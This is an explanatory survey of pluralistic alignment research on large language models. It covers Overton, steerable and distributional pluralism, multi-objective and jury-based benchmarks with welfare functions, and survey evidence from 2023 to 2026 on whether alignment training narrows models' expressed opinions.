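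Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, express the comparison as two fractions:

$$\text{Coverage}=\frac{|\mathcal{O}_M\cap\mathcal{O}_H|}{|\mathcal{O}_H|},\qquad \text{Validity}=\frac{|\mathcal{O}_M\cap\mathcal{O}_H|}{|\mathcal{O}_M|}.$$

Here $\mathcal{O}_H$ is the set of views that people support or find defensible, and $\mathcal{O}_M$ is the set the model presents. A reply that mentions only the ban and the fee has coverage of two-thirds and validity of 1. The reply with the tyres has coverage of 1 and validity of three-quarters. Coverage alone would reward a model for listing as many views as possible, whether or not anyone holds them.

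Sorensen and colleagues see advice as the main use. They cite findings that language models give confident but inconsistent advice, and that this advice influences users' judgement. A reply that sets out several considerations lets the user weigh them. They also mention mathematical proofs, where seeing more than one approach can help.

They concede that a badly drawn window could create false balance by presenting a weak position as equal to a strong one. They suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has, but note that language models were poor at this. Even in the city example, it is not obvious which measure of support to state, because the fee ranks last by first choices but first by pairwise votes.

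*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with the roadmap, calls the idea reasonable pluralism, after Rawls. It rates the idea well for usefulness, fairness and the user's freedom but poorly for safety and clarity. Replies that cover every side tend to be long and may contain irrelevant material included only for coverage. Sorensen and colleagues point out that training on human ratings may also work against such replies, because raters tend to prefer assertive answers.

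People may not find even a complete list fair. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) predicts that the stronger a model makes the case for one side, the less fair the reply will seem to the other. Ratto and colleagues object to the list itself, because it separates opinions from the social positions that produce them. They want a model to attach each view to a role. In a hospital, for instance, a clinician, an administrator and a patient advocate have different duties and accept different kinds of justification, so a list of their conclusions leaves out much of what divides them.

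### A view on request

Steerable pluralism lets a user or developer choose which view the model reflects. The options form a set of attributes $\mathcal{A}$, where an attribute $a$ can be a culture, a school of political or philosophical thought, a particular value, or a combination of these. Sorensen and colleagues define a response as faithfully reflecting an attribute if it is consistent with the attribute or follows from it. A model is steerably pluralistic with respect to $\mathcal{A}$ if, given a query $x$ and any $a$ in $\mathcal{A}$, its response $\mathcal{M}(x,a)$ faithfully reflects $a$. A model might be steerable towards two political parties and nothing else, so calling a model steerable means little without specifying $\mathcal{A}$.

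In the city example, a user who asks for the view of the residents who most want cars out of the centre gets an argument for the ban, while one who asks for the view of those who prefer things as they are gets an argument for no change. Some attributes don't match a single option. Wu and Bodhwani use a very similar question, whether a city should expand its car-free streets, and steer the model to put access for people with limited mobility first. That priority is consistent with a ban that exempts disabled drivers and with a fee that they don't have to pay, but it doesn't require either. The definition permits a test that accepts any answer consistent with the attribute, as well as a stricter one that accepts only an answer that follows from it.

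Sorensen and colleagues propose that people, or reward models tuned to particular attributes, score each response for faithfulness. An ethical theory may allow only one faithful answer to a dilemma, but a group of people usually allows several because its members disagree, so the researcher may need an Overton window for that group.

It is easy to mistake any change in a model's answers for success. Wu and Bodhwani therefore ask whether steering brings the model closer to what the group's members actually say:

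$$\Delta_g = D\big(P_0,P_H^g\big)-D\big(P_{s=g},P_H^g\big).$$

$P_H^g$ is the distribution of answers in group $g$, $P_0$ is the model's distribution without steering, and $P_{s=g}$ is its distribution when steered towards the group. $D$ measures the distance between two distributions. One choice is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares.

Suppose that among residents over 65, 20 per cent favour the ban, 30 per cent the fee and 50 per cent no change. Without steering, a model recommends the ban 45 per cent of the time, the fee 25 per cent and no change 30 per cent, which puts it at a distance of 0.25 from the group. When told to answer as a resident over 65, it recommends no change every time. The distance rises to 0.50, so $\Delta_g$ is −0.25. Steering has made the model less representative of the group because it now gives only the group's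 most common opinion.

Sorensen and colleagues warn of this kind of stereotyping, particularly when attributes are broad. In some cases they recommend testing attributes in combination, such as age and gender. Wu and Bodhwani point out that each subdivision leaves fewer survey respondents to compare the model with. They also suggest including questions on which groups agree, because a model that answers these differently for each group is exaggerating the differences between them.

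The argument for accepting these risks is that many language models lean towards the views of people who are male, White, American, liberal and wealthy. If training fixes those views so firmly that instructions can't change them, the model is of little use to anyone else. Sorensen and colleagues expect steerable models to help with writing, brainstorming, fiction, mental health support and simulations of social life. They acknowledge that developers will have to rule out some attributes, such as those that amount to hate speech, and that the choice could be arbitrary.

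Steering also depends on what users think to ask for. A resident who has never heard of a congestion fee will not ask for the arguments for one. Fisher and colleagues note that people prefer models that reinforce their own views, so many users would probably steer an assistant towards what they already believe. Each user could then hear only one side, even if the model serves people with opposing views.

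### The answers of a population

Distributional pluralism concerns how often a model gives each answer. The developer first chooses a reference population $G$. The model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to $G$ if, for a given prompt, it is as likely to give each response as the population is:

$$P_{\mathcal{M}}(y\mid x)=P_G(y\mid x)\quad\text{for every } y.$$

If the population is the 100 residents, the model recommends the ban in 45 per cent of conversations, no change in 30 per cent and the fee in 25 per cent, as if it drew a resident at random each time and repeated that resident's first choice.

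Each user still gets a single recommendation, and the variety appears only when someone compares many conversations. The frequencies are also a poor guide to what the city should do, because the model recommends the fee, the Condorcet winner, least often.

Ordinary training on human ratings would do nearly the opposite. If the reward scores are the ones that best fit the residents' votes, and the starting model gives the three answers equally often, then with $\beta=10$ the trained model recommends the fee about 99 per cent of the time. The fee is the compromise, but the model's answers no longer show that the residents disagree. Which of the two models is better depends on whether the user wants a recommendation or wants to know what the residents think.

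Most of the uses that Sorensen and colleagues list for a distributionally pluralistic model are in research. Such a model could stand in for a population when researchers simulate a society or try out a survey before paying for real respondents. It could also help researchers study the internet as a record of culture.

To measure this form, researchers need questions to which they know the population's answers, for example from a census survey or an opinion poll. They then calculate the distance between the population's distribution and the model's. The total variation distance between the residents and the model that nearly always recommends the fee is 0.74, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. Sorensen and colleagues favour comparing whole distributions over comparing a group's average answer with the model's, and they applied such a comparison to models before and after alignment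 training.

A model can have a small distance and still make serious errors. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one in which 80 per cent choose an option and another in which 20 per cent do. A model that swaps the two groups' opinions matches the overall 50–50 split exactly, but its distance from each group is 0.6. In a second example, people divide 70, 20 and 10 per cent between three answers, and the model divides 70, 30 and 0. The distance is only 0.1, but the model never gives the answer that 10 per cent of people chose. The distance also depends on how the researcher obtains the model's distribution, because the model's probabilities for the first word of an answer, a sample of its full answers and its own estimate in percentages can all give different results.

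Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge an inherent drawback of this definition, which is that a faithful model often expresses a harmful opinion if that opinion is common. They suggest excluding such opinions with a window of reasonable answers, as in Overton pluralism, but the model then stops matching the population. For example, if a fifth of the population holds the excluded opinion and the developer scales up the rest in proportion, every other answer becomes a quarter more frequent in the model than in the population.

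The definition also needs a population, and they ask who that would be for a general assistant such as ChatGPT but don't propose an answer. Ratto and colleagues list candidates, including all users worldwide, local communities, experts in the subject, and groups that have historically had little say. They add that opinions change over time and that existing distributions of opinion partly reflect inequality, so a model that copies them may reproduce existing exclusions. For many open-ended questions, no one has data on people's opinions for a model to match. Random variation in answers is also unwelcome where an operator needs tight control, as in customer support.

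In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues knew of no training method designed to improve the match. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) claims that its method is the first to improve the match over models without alignment training when tested on datasets it wasn't trained on.

Wu and Bodhwani treat the choice of population as separate from the choice between the three forms, which seems right because all three forms need a population. Whether free parking for everyone is a reasonable answer may depend on whether researchers survey the city's residents or people who drive in from the suburbs. And no one can tell whether a model has faithfully adopted the view of older residents without knowing what older residents think. The 2024 definitions make the population explicit only for the distributional form, which can suggest that the other two don't require choosing one.

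### Three demands on one model

Sorensen and colleagues say that a single model may be unable to satisfy all their definitions, and give Overton and distributional pluralism as the pair that may conflict. In the city example, an Overton-pluralistic model asked the same question repeatedly presents all three options every time, while a distributionally pluralistic model that matches the residents' first choices presents one option each time and varies which one. The two requirements coincide only in trivial cases, such as when the whole population gives the same answer and that answer is the only reasonable one.

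Steerable pluralism is easier to combine with either of the others because it specifies what the model should do when a prompt includes an attribute. The same assistant could list all three options by default and argue for the ban on request. It could also reproduce the residents' frequencies if a researcher asked it to answer as a randomly chosen resident. Wu and Bodhwani describe the three forms as complementary and note that some systems pursue more than one. The conflict is over what a model should do when the user specifies nothing, though training for one behaviour could interfere with another. For example, a model trained to mention every side may keep doing so when a user asks for only one.

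Overton pluralism has the strongest case of the three as a default for an assistant that gives advice. It lets a user see that others disagree and does not require the user to know the options beforehand. But it also relies the most on someone's judgement of what is reasonable.

### Who decides what is reasonable

The three forms require developers to decide, respectively, which answers belong in the Overton window, which attributes users may request, and whose frequencies to match. Sorensen and colleagues admit that these choices may be subjective and that several of their definitions are hard to put into practice. They call this a necessary difficulty of being precise and ask developers to justify their decisions. To define the window, they suggest polls, thresholds of support and top-down restrictions.

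A threshold is less objective than it sounds, because its effect depends on where it is set and what it counts. If an option needs 20 first choices among the 100 residents, all three qualify. If it needs 30, the fee drops out, although no resident ranks it last. Even a threshold of 20 can exclude the fee if the survey lists a low fee and a high fee as separate answers and the fee's 25 supporters split 13 to 12. It would be better to ask residents directly which options are reasonable, as Sorensen and colleagues also suggest. Residents who prefer a ban might well call the fee reasonable, and their approval would then count.

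Someone still has to decide whom to ask. Commuters from outside the city would have to pay the fee, but they are not among the 100 residents. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines legitimate stakeholders as groups whose welfare, rights, institutional role, domain authority or accountability obligations a decision materially affects. This definition would include the commuters, as well as shopkeepers and bus companies, but it does not specify how much each should count.

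*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* compares this problem to the one Wikipedia's editors face when they decide which positions to exclude as fringe. It adds that an AI system has a harder task because it must respond to arbitrary questions. Editors can argue for weeks about one article, but an assistant's developer cannot review every boundary in advance, so the assistant needs a general method that produces a window for new questions.

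An assistant that gives only one answer also draws a boundary, since it excludes every other answer, including those that most people would accept as reasonable. Fisher and colleagues argue that taking no position implicitly favours the stronger side. *POW* (2025) mapped the windows of existing language models by instructing them to take extreme political positions and recording which views they would express. The need to draw a boundary is therefore a poor reason to prefer conventional alignment, though it does justify asking developers where their boundary lies and how they chose it.

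In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, written for an ICML workshop on pluralistic alignment, Kazeev and Phan (2026) want to set limits on which values an AI system should represent before it tries to represent many of them. They agree that averaging preferences conceals a choice about whose values count. But they think that representing everyone's values is dangerous as a main goal, because some widely held values make societies fail. They argue that a system that faithfully encodes every group's prejudices is still biased and only offers a choice of biases.

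Kazeev and Phan support this with surveys. About 30 per cent of adults worldwide believe that bringing up a child properly requires physical punishment. In Lebanon, 54 per cent of citizens had used personal connections to obtain public services, and 68 per cent of Europeans agree that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain services. The last two figures show what people do or expect, not what they approve of. Kazeev and Phan themselves describe such behaviour as a rational response to bad institutions. They worry that an assistant that helps people adapt to those institutions will also help preserve them.

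They propose fixed minimum standards instead. An assistant should aim for competence, which they measure by results, such as whether a business plan leads to a viable business. It must pursue that aim within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They choose these standards because each can be judged by something other than popularity. For example, accuracy can be checked against the facts, and the model's internal probabilities show whether it is expressing more confidence than it has. If no response satisfies all the constraints, the assistant can refuse.

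Above the floor, they leave a great deal of room for pluralism. They say an assistant should adapt its language and manners to the user. On real trade-offs, such as growth against conservation, it should also adapt its recommendations, and they call Overton pluralism highly appropriate for these cases. They reject adaptation that falls below the floor, such as treating bribery as acceptable where it is common, or reproducing misogyny at the exact rate found in a population.

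Under both papers, an assistant asked the question about cars should present a ban, a fee and no change, because all three are lawful and each trades some people's interests against others'. Under both, it should also decline to help a resident bribe an official for an exemption, though under the 2024 definitions this holds only if the developer has restricted help with crime. Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that Sorensen and colleagues already accept limits on safety grounds and the exclusion of hateful responses, but they complain that researchers on pluralism often treat such limits as secondary.

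The proposals differ mainly in what popularity can justify. Under the 2024 definition, an answer is reasonable if a significant part of the population agrees with it, unless a developer intervenes, and the definition says only that restrictions "may apply". The belief that children need physical punishment would therefore enter the window by default. Kazeev and Phan exclude any view that breaches the floor, however much support it has. This makes their proposal safer if a developer neglects to add restrictions, and it is the stronger part of their argument. Bao and colleagues also apply hard constraints on safety, legality and privacy before they ask whether a system should show several positions, personalise its answer or refer the matter to a participatory process.

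Their objection to distributional pluralism is weaker, because it overlooks what the model is for. A researcher who uses a model to pilot a survey on attitudes to women needs it to give misogynistic answers as often as the population does. A model that gave fewer would be inaccurate, and accuracy is part of the floor. The objection does apply to an assistant that gives advice, but Sorensen and colleagues do not recommend matching frequencies for that use. They also name harmful majority opinions as a limit of the method.

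The floor also excludes less than Kazeev and Phan suggest. They say that commitments such as theirs keep an AI from endorsing caste segregation, but it is hard to see which of the four does so where segregation is legal. An assistant could recommend it to a user who wants it without stating a falsehood, concealing anything or failing to achieve the user's aim. In reply to a related objection, Kazeev and Phan say that gender roles, unlike accuracy, have no external standard. By their own test, disputes about gender roles would then seem to be legitimate trade-offs. Physical punishment is an easier case for them, because evidence that it harms children bears on whether advice to use it is competent.

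To rule out segregation, a developer would need a further principle, such as equal rights. Ratto and colleagues, who also want explicit limits, include constraints based on rights as well as safety. But equal rights is itself a value that some populations reject, and no measurement can show that they are mistaken in the way that one can correct a false belief about vaccines. Adding the principle would make the floor more protective, but the developer could no longer claim that external benchmarks alone justify it.

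Someone must also decide how strictly to apply the floor. Kazeev and Phan would let an assistant write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial, and they admit that how much exaggeration they allow is a compromise with what users will accept. They propose that developers publish each version of the floor with reasons, so that affected communities, researchers and regulators can challenge it. Developers could publish an Overton window's thresholds and exclusions in the same way, and nothing in the 2024 framework rules this out.

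## February 2024, benchmarks with more than one objective

Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, measure a single objective. In addition to three kinds of pluralistic model, Sorensen and colleagues defined three kinds of benchmark that measure several things separately. A multi-objective benchmark reports a score for each objective. A trade-off steerable benchmark tests whether one model can shift its balance between objectives on request. A jury-pluralistic benchmark measures how well a model satisfies each member of a chosen group.

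### Reporting every objective

An objective can be anything that gives a model a number, such as its accuracy on a test or how often it obeys a rule against offering financial advice. Model $\mathcal{M}_1$ is a Pareto improvement on model $\mathcal{M}_2$ if it scores at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one:

$$o_i(\mathcal{M}_1)\ge o_i(\mathcal{M}_2)\ \text{for every } i,\qquad o_j(\mathcal{M}_1)>o_j(\mathcal{M}_2)\ \text{for some } j.$$

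The top of the leaderboard is the set of models on which no other model is a Pareto improvement. Take three invented models:

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 60 |
| Q | 70 | 85 |
| R | 65 | 80 |

Q beats R on both objectives, so R can be ruled out, but neither P nor Q beats the other on both. To choose between them, a developer needs a way to combine the scores into one number, which Sorensen and colleagues call a commensurating function. Q wins by 77.5 to 75 if the objectives have equal weight, but P wins by 80 to 75 if helpfulness counts twice. Ordinary alignment training makes the same trade-off through its mixture of data or its raters' vague preferences, where nobody can inspect it. A multi-objective benchmark reports the scores separately, so anyone who disagrees with the weights can try others.

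The drawback is that Pareto improvements become rarer as objectives are added. If two models' scores on ten objectives are unrelated, the chance that one model is a Pareto improvement over the other is 1 in 512. A model that refuses every request could also stay on the Pareto frontier if no other model is as harmless. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that the frontier can include many models, and that it is difficult to decide how many objectives to use and how detailed they should be.

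### Moving between weightings

A trade-off steerable benchmark starts with a set $\mathcal{F}$ of commensurating functions, for example different weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness. Write $\mathcal{M}_f$ for the model when steered towards the function $f$. The model counts as steerable if, judged by any $f$ in the set, the setting meant for $f$ does at least as well as every other setting:

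$$f(\mathcal{M}_f)\ge f(\mathcal{M}_{f'})\quad\text{for every } f,f'\in\mathcal{F}.$$

A model that ignores steering altogether passes, because the two sides are then equal. The score that Sorensen and colleagues suggest is more informative:

$$\sum_{f\in\mathcal{F}} f(\mathcal{M}_f).$$

Suppose $\mathcal{F}$ contains helpfulness alone, harmlessness alone and their average. A model fixed at 70 on both objectives has a total score of 210. A model that can be steered to 90 and 40, 40 and 90, or 70 and 70 scores 250. But a weaker model that can be steered to 65 and 30, 30 and 65, or 50 and 50 scores only 180, less than the fixed model. The sum mixes general ability with steerability. Reporting how far each model exceeds its own best fixed setting would separate the two. The gains here are 0, 40 and 30.

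In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues knew of no standard benchmark of this type for language models. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, still found none and adapted two existing datasets. One contains morally subjective questions from the forum AskReddit with chatbot replies, labelled for six moral concerns such as care and authority. The other rates replies for five qualities, including correctness and verbosity. The test gives a model a target profile, such as high on care and low on authority, and checks whether it picks the reply that fits best. With seven levels for each of the six moral concerns, there are 117,649 possible full profiles. The test departs from the 2024 definition, in which more of every objective is better, because a target can specify less authority or fewer words.

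Adams and colleagues produced the moral labels by adding up three annotators' judgements so that conflicting judgements cancelled out. This may make the labels more reliable, but it treats disagreement as noise even though the benchmark is meant for pluralism.

*Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) warns that steerability also carries a risk, because a user who can adjust the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness can make answers less safe. The paper leaves governance to decide which trade-offs users can adjust. It also found that response length and repetition affect reward models' scores, so a model could appear to shift on a value when its answers have only become wordier.

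### A jury and a welfare function

The 2024 framework uses social choice theory directly in its jury-pluralistic benchmark, which treats each juror as an objective. Juror $i$ has a function $j_i(x,y)$ that gives the utility of response $y$ to query $x$, and a welfare function $w$ combines all the jurors' utilities into a score for the response. The framework takes the jury from jury learning and the welfare functions from DeepMind's work on consensus statements. Arrow's theorem does not rule out this approach because jurors supply utilities instead of rankings, but the benchmark requires comparing utilities between people, which Arrow refused to do.

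Sorensen and colleagues use the same family of functions as Bakker and colleagues, which runs from the average utility at $\alpha=0$ through the geometric mean at $\alpha=1$ towards the lowest utility as $\alpha$ grows. It contains every welfare function that satisfies a certain set of six axioms. The number $\alpha$ measures inequality aversion. As *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026) explains, the social value of a little extra utility for someone who has $u$ is proportional to $u^{-\alpha}$. A small gain for a juror with utility 1 therefore counts the same as an equal gain for a juror with utility 3 when $\alpha=0$, three times as much when $\alpha=1$ and nine times as much when $\alpha=2$.

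Halpern and colleagues give a simple case. Response $y$ gives every juror a utility of 2, while response $z$ gives half the jurors 3 and the other half 1. At $\alpha=2$, the formula averages the reciprocals of the utilities, here 1/3 and 1, to get 2/3 and then inverts the result, so $z$ scores 1.5. The last column adds a response $v$ that gives half the jurors 4 and half 1:

| Inequality aversion | $y$ (2 for all) | $z$ (3 or 1) | $v$ (4 or 1) |
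|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha=0$ | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| $\alpha=1$ | 2 | 1.73 | 2 |
| $\alpha=2$ | 2 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| $\alpha\to\infty$ | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Responses $y$ and $z$ tie at $\alpha=0$, and $y$ is better at any higher $\alpha$. Response $v$ is better than $y$ when $\alpha$ is below 1 and worse when it is above 1. Two benchmarks with the same jury and ratings but different values of $\alpha$ can therefore rank $y$ and $v$ in opposite orders.

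As an alternative to this family, Sorensen and colleagues also suggest counting the jurors whose utility exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold from 1.5 to 2.5 changes the share of jurors $y$ satisfies from all to none, while $z$ satisfies half at either threshold. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) instead subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the average. This formula can lower a response's score when some jurors gain and none lose. If the multiple is 2, a response that gives half the jurors a utility of 2 and the other half 10 scores −2, below $y$, although no juror is worse off than under $y$.

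A benchmark also contains many queries, and the result can depend on whether the researcher averages over them before or after calculating welfare. Suppose one answer gives half the jury 3 and the rest 1, and the next answer does the reverse. Every juror averages 2, so welfare calculated from these averages is 2 for any $\alpha$. If the researcher calculates welfare for each answer and then averages, the result at $\alpha=1$ is 1.73. *When to Ask a Question* (2026), which uses the same kind of one-parameter family to study when an assistant should ask for clarification, calculates welfare from realised outcomes rather than from each person's expected outcome. The 2024 definition applies $w$ to a single response, which also suggests calculating welfare before averaging, but it does not say how to combine queries.

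### Values without a common measure

Any commensurating function assumes that its objectives can be traded against one another. Isaiah Berlin, whom Sorensen and colleagues cite in favour of pluralism, thought that many human values have no common measure. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. His example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. If the options were equally good, making the student's role in the war slightly more useful should settle the choice, but it does not. No pair of scores can represent this, since two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

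Sorensen and colleagues concede that trade-off steerable benchmarks, and most of machine learning, are incompatible with incommensurable values, and that the jury approach also assumes commensurability.

Multi-objective benchmarks avoid the assumption as long as nobody combines the scores. Wang objects that Pareto comparisons still cannot recognise a hard choice, because they leave two options unranked whether the options are incommensurable, equally good or easy for any sensible person to choose between. *The Specification Trap* (2025) adds that a system must eventually act, and that picking one of the unranked options always requires a hidden weighting, an arbitrary choice or a human decision. These objections are serious for an AI agent that has to act, but less so for a benchmark, which can report the scores without choosing. Wang himself describes a study that simulated hundreds of policies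 for allocating donated livers, identified those that were worse all round, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

A jury benchmark has to go further, because it needs a figure to maximise. The best argument for it is that each juror weighs the values by rating the whole response, so nobody has to set fixed weights for liberty and equality. This helps when jurors disagree but are each sure of their own view, but a juror who is torn, like Sartre's student, cannot honestly give a single rating.

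### Jurors on one scale

Sorensen and colleagues note that even jurors who can all give numbers may use the scale differently. Where the scale starts can also change the result. At $\alpha=1$, $y$ and $v$ tie, but adding one point to every rating makes $v$ win by 3.16 to 3, and subtracting one makes $y$ win by 1 to 0. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) points out that a single person with zero utility reduces both the product of utilities and their minimum to zero, whatever everyone else receives. Shifting every rating by the same amount doesn't change how the plain average ranks the options, but a juror with extreme ratings can dominate the average.

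One reply is to measure something that means the same for everyone. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) define a person's utility as the accuracy of the preference labels that stand for that person in the training data. They add 0.5 to every utility, then use the same family of welfare functions to decide whose preferences to ask about, with AI-generated labels filling in the rest. In one setting they gave a target group double weight and set inequality aversion to the equivalent of $\alpha=6$. Asking for true labels on 20 per cent of comparisons then closed 75 to 86 per cent of the gap in predictive performance between models trained only on AI labels and models trained only on true ones. The individuals were synthetic personas, and accuracy does not measure satisfaction, because a model can correctly predict what a juror wants and still give the juror something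 else.

### Finding out what jurors want

Sorensen and colleagues first list the limitation that estimating each juror's function precisely may take a great many ratings. They suggest grouping jurors by traits such as nationality, though jury learning had gained most of its accuracy from information about individuals.

Comparisons are easier to collect than ratings but do not record how strongly jurors feel. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per rater therefore cannot show which response an egalitarian welfare function should favour, but that two can be enough if preferences meet mild structural conditions.

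Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, describes each juror's reward model as a weighted mixture of a few shared reward functions, with only the weights differing from person to person. She cites a result that ten comparisons are enough to estimate these weights. Methods that predict individual raters have improved too. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports a model that matches or beats jury learning across the datasets tested and trains in about half the time. The data objection has weakened more since 2024 than the other two, although Sorensen and colleagues would still want human annotators to check any benchmark that relies on simulated jurors.

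### Who sits on the jury, and who has built one

Sorensen and colleagues leave open who should sit on the jury. They mention a representative panel of a country, a panel of experts, and a jury that deliberately overrepresents some groups, such as users who face extra harassment online. The choice of jury can matter as much as $\alpha$. If the group that gets 3 from response $z$ makes up 70 per cent of the jury instead of half, the score of $z$ at $\alpha=1$ rises from 1.73 to 2.16, and $z$ beats $y$.

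They don't choose a welfare function either. They only warn that majoritarian functions risk a tyranny of the majority and that utilitarian functions risk being swayed by fanatics. *What is the public's social welfare function?* sets out to estimate the public's inequality aversion, $\alpha$, which a benchmark's designer could use instead of guessing. But if people differ over $\alpha$, the designer needs another rule to combine their answers.

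No benchmark from 2025 or 2026 seems to implement the whole definition, with individual jurors, measured utilities and a declared welfare function. The closest in name, *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025), has 20 language models distribute tasks within a simulated community and scores them on efficiency and equality. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) is closer to the definition, although it uses groups instead of individual jurors. It reports both the average match with several groups and the match with the worst-served group, which correspond to the two ends of the $\alpha$ scale. On its ranking tasks, a model trained on population averages scored 0.31 to 0.50 on average and 0.25 to 0.41 for the worst-served group.

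Freedman built a jury of individual reward models to choose a model's answers, not to compare models. The jurors rank candidate answers, and a voting rule picks the winner. In tests with simulated annotators from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, both the make-up of the jury and the voting rule could substantially change the result.

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) compares models without using utilities. It starts from LMArena, a website where users vote between two models' answers and a Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into a ranking. Suppose 60 per cent of users rank six models from $a$ to $f$ and 40 per cent rank them in reverse. The leaderboard's top three are then $a$, $b$ and $c$, the last three choices of the 40 per cent. The paper requires local stability, which means that for every $k$, no more than a $1/k$ share of users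 may prefer any one excluded model to all of the top $k$. The ranking fails because 40 per cent of users, more than a third, prefer $f$ to all of the top three. A top three of $a$, $b$ and $f$ would pass.

They simulated users of 20 leading models, with preferences clustered around LMArena's prompt categories. When users' preferences stayed close to their cluster's ranking, the Bradley–Terry leaderboard failed the test for its top four and top five models. Two rankings built for stability passed for every number of top models. The method uses only each user's order of preference, so it does not need to compare utilities between users, but it cannot distinguish a faction that mildly prefers an excluded model from one that finds the whole top group useless. It also requires control over which pairs of models each user sees, so LMArena could not apply it to the votes it has already collected.

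## Does alignment training narrow a model's opinions? Evidence from 2023 to 2026

Before alignment training, a language model learns to predict text written by many people. If 45 per cent of the writers who discuss a question recommend banning cars, the model predicts best by recommending a ban about 45 per cent of the time. Training on human ratings doesn't preserve these proportions, and strong optimisation can turn a 55 to 45 split among raters into near-unanimous answers from the model. Sorensen and colleagues therefore hypothesised that current alignment techniques can reduce distributional pluralism with respect to internet users. They supported this with two earlier studies and a test of their own, which they called an initial indication.

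Training could reduce the match by moving a model towards some people's opinions and away from others', or by making it give fewer of the different answers found within each group.

### Opinion polls as tests

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked panels of Americans. The researchers put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Some were base models, trained only to predict text, and others had received further training on instructions or human feedback. The researchers measured the probability that a model gave to each answer's letter as its next output, rather than sampling answers, and compared these probabilities with the answers of all Pew's respondents and of 60 demographic groups.

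Most of the answers form a scale, so the researchers used the Wasserstein distance, which counts how much probability has to move and how many steps along the scale. For a question with $N$ options, the score is

$$1-\frac{\mathrm{WD}(D_{\text{model}},D_{\text{people}})}{N-1}.$$

If everyone chose "a great deal" on a four-point scale, a model that always chose the next option, "a fair amount", would score 0.67, and one that always chose "not at all" would score 0. By total variation distance, both models would be equally wrong.

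Each of the 60 groups was closer to the American public as a whole than any model was. The newest OpenAI model tested, text-davinci-003, was also a worse match than the company's base model, davinci. Between davinci and text-davinci-003, the average score fell from 0.772 to 0.661 for very conservative respondents, from 0.792 to 0.705 for moderates and from 0.768 to 0.711 for very liberal respondents. The match therefore worsened for all three groups, and least for very liberal respondents, although Santurkar and colleagues describe a shift towards liberals. AI21's feedback-trained model, however, hardly differed from that company's base models.

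OpenAI's result arose mainly because text-davinci-003 gave more than 99 per cent of the probability to one option on most questions. Santurkar and colleagues compared the model with exaggerated versions of each political group, in which nearly everyone gives the group's most common answer. On contentious topics, the model's answers were close to those of the exaggerated liberals and moderates. If they had compared only the most common answers, the model would have appeared highly representative of Democrats.

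Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the approach beyond the United States. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. They tested one Anthropic model that had already been trained with RLHF and Constitutional AI, a method that uses a written list of principles. Its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35 per cent. Among survey respondents, 41.2 per cent of Americans, 48.7 per cent of Turks and 83.1 per cent of Russians chose the economy.

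This result can't show that alignment training caused the narrowness, because there was no base model for comparison. Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of RLHF and, to their surprise, found no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. But that doesn't rule out narrowing, since a model's answers can become more concentrated and still be closest to those of people in the same countries.

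Naming a country in the prompt changed the model's answers without restoring their variety. By default, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8 per cent when asked about sex between unmarried adults. When Durmus and colleagues asked how someone from Russia would answer, the figure rose to 73.9 per cent, though only about 31 per cent of Russians chose it. The model gave "morally acceptable" 0.5 per cent, but 42.1 per cent of Russians chose it.

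### The same models before and after training

Sorensen and colleagues compared base models with their aligned versions directly. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with their midpoint $M$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q).$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions. For distributions with no overlap, it is 0.83 with natural logarithms and 1 with base-2 logarithms. If people split 55 to 45 and a model splits 98 to 2, the distance is 0.39 with natural logarithms. For comparison, Sorensen and colleagues put the distance between Japanese and American opinions at 0.26.

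They used 741 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and a 120-item personality questionnaire with 600,000 human responses. A base model may continue a question instead of answering it, so each prompt began with three sample questions with randomly chosen answers, which taught the model to reply with a letter. They averaged the results over five such prompts.

| Model | US opinions, before | US opinions, after | Personality, before | Personality, after |
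|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

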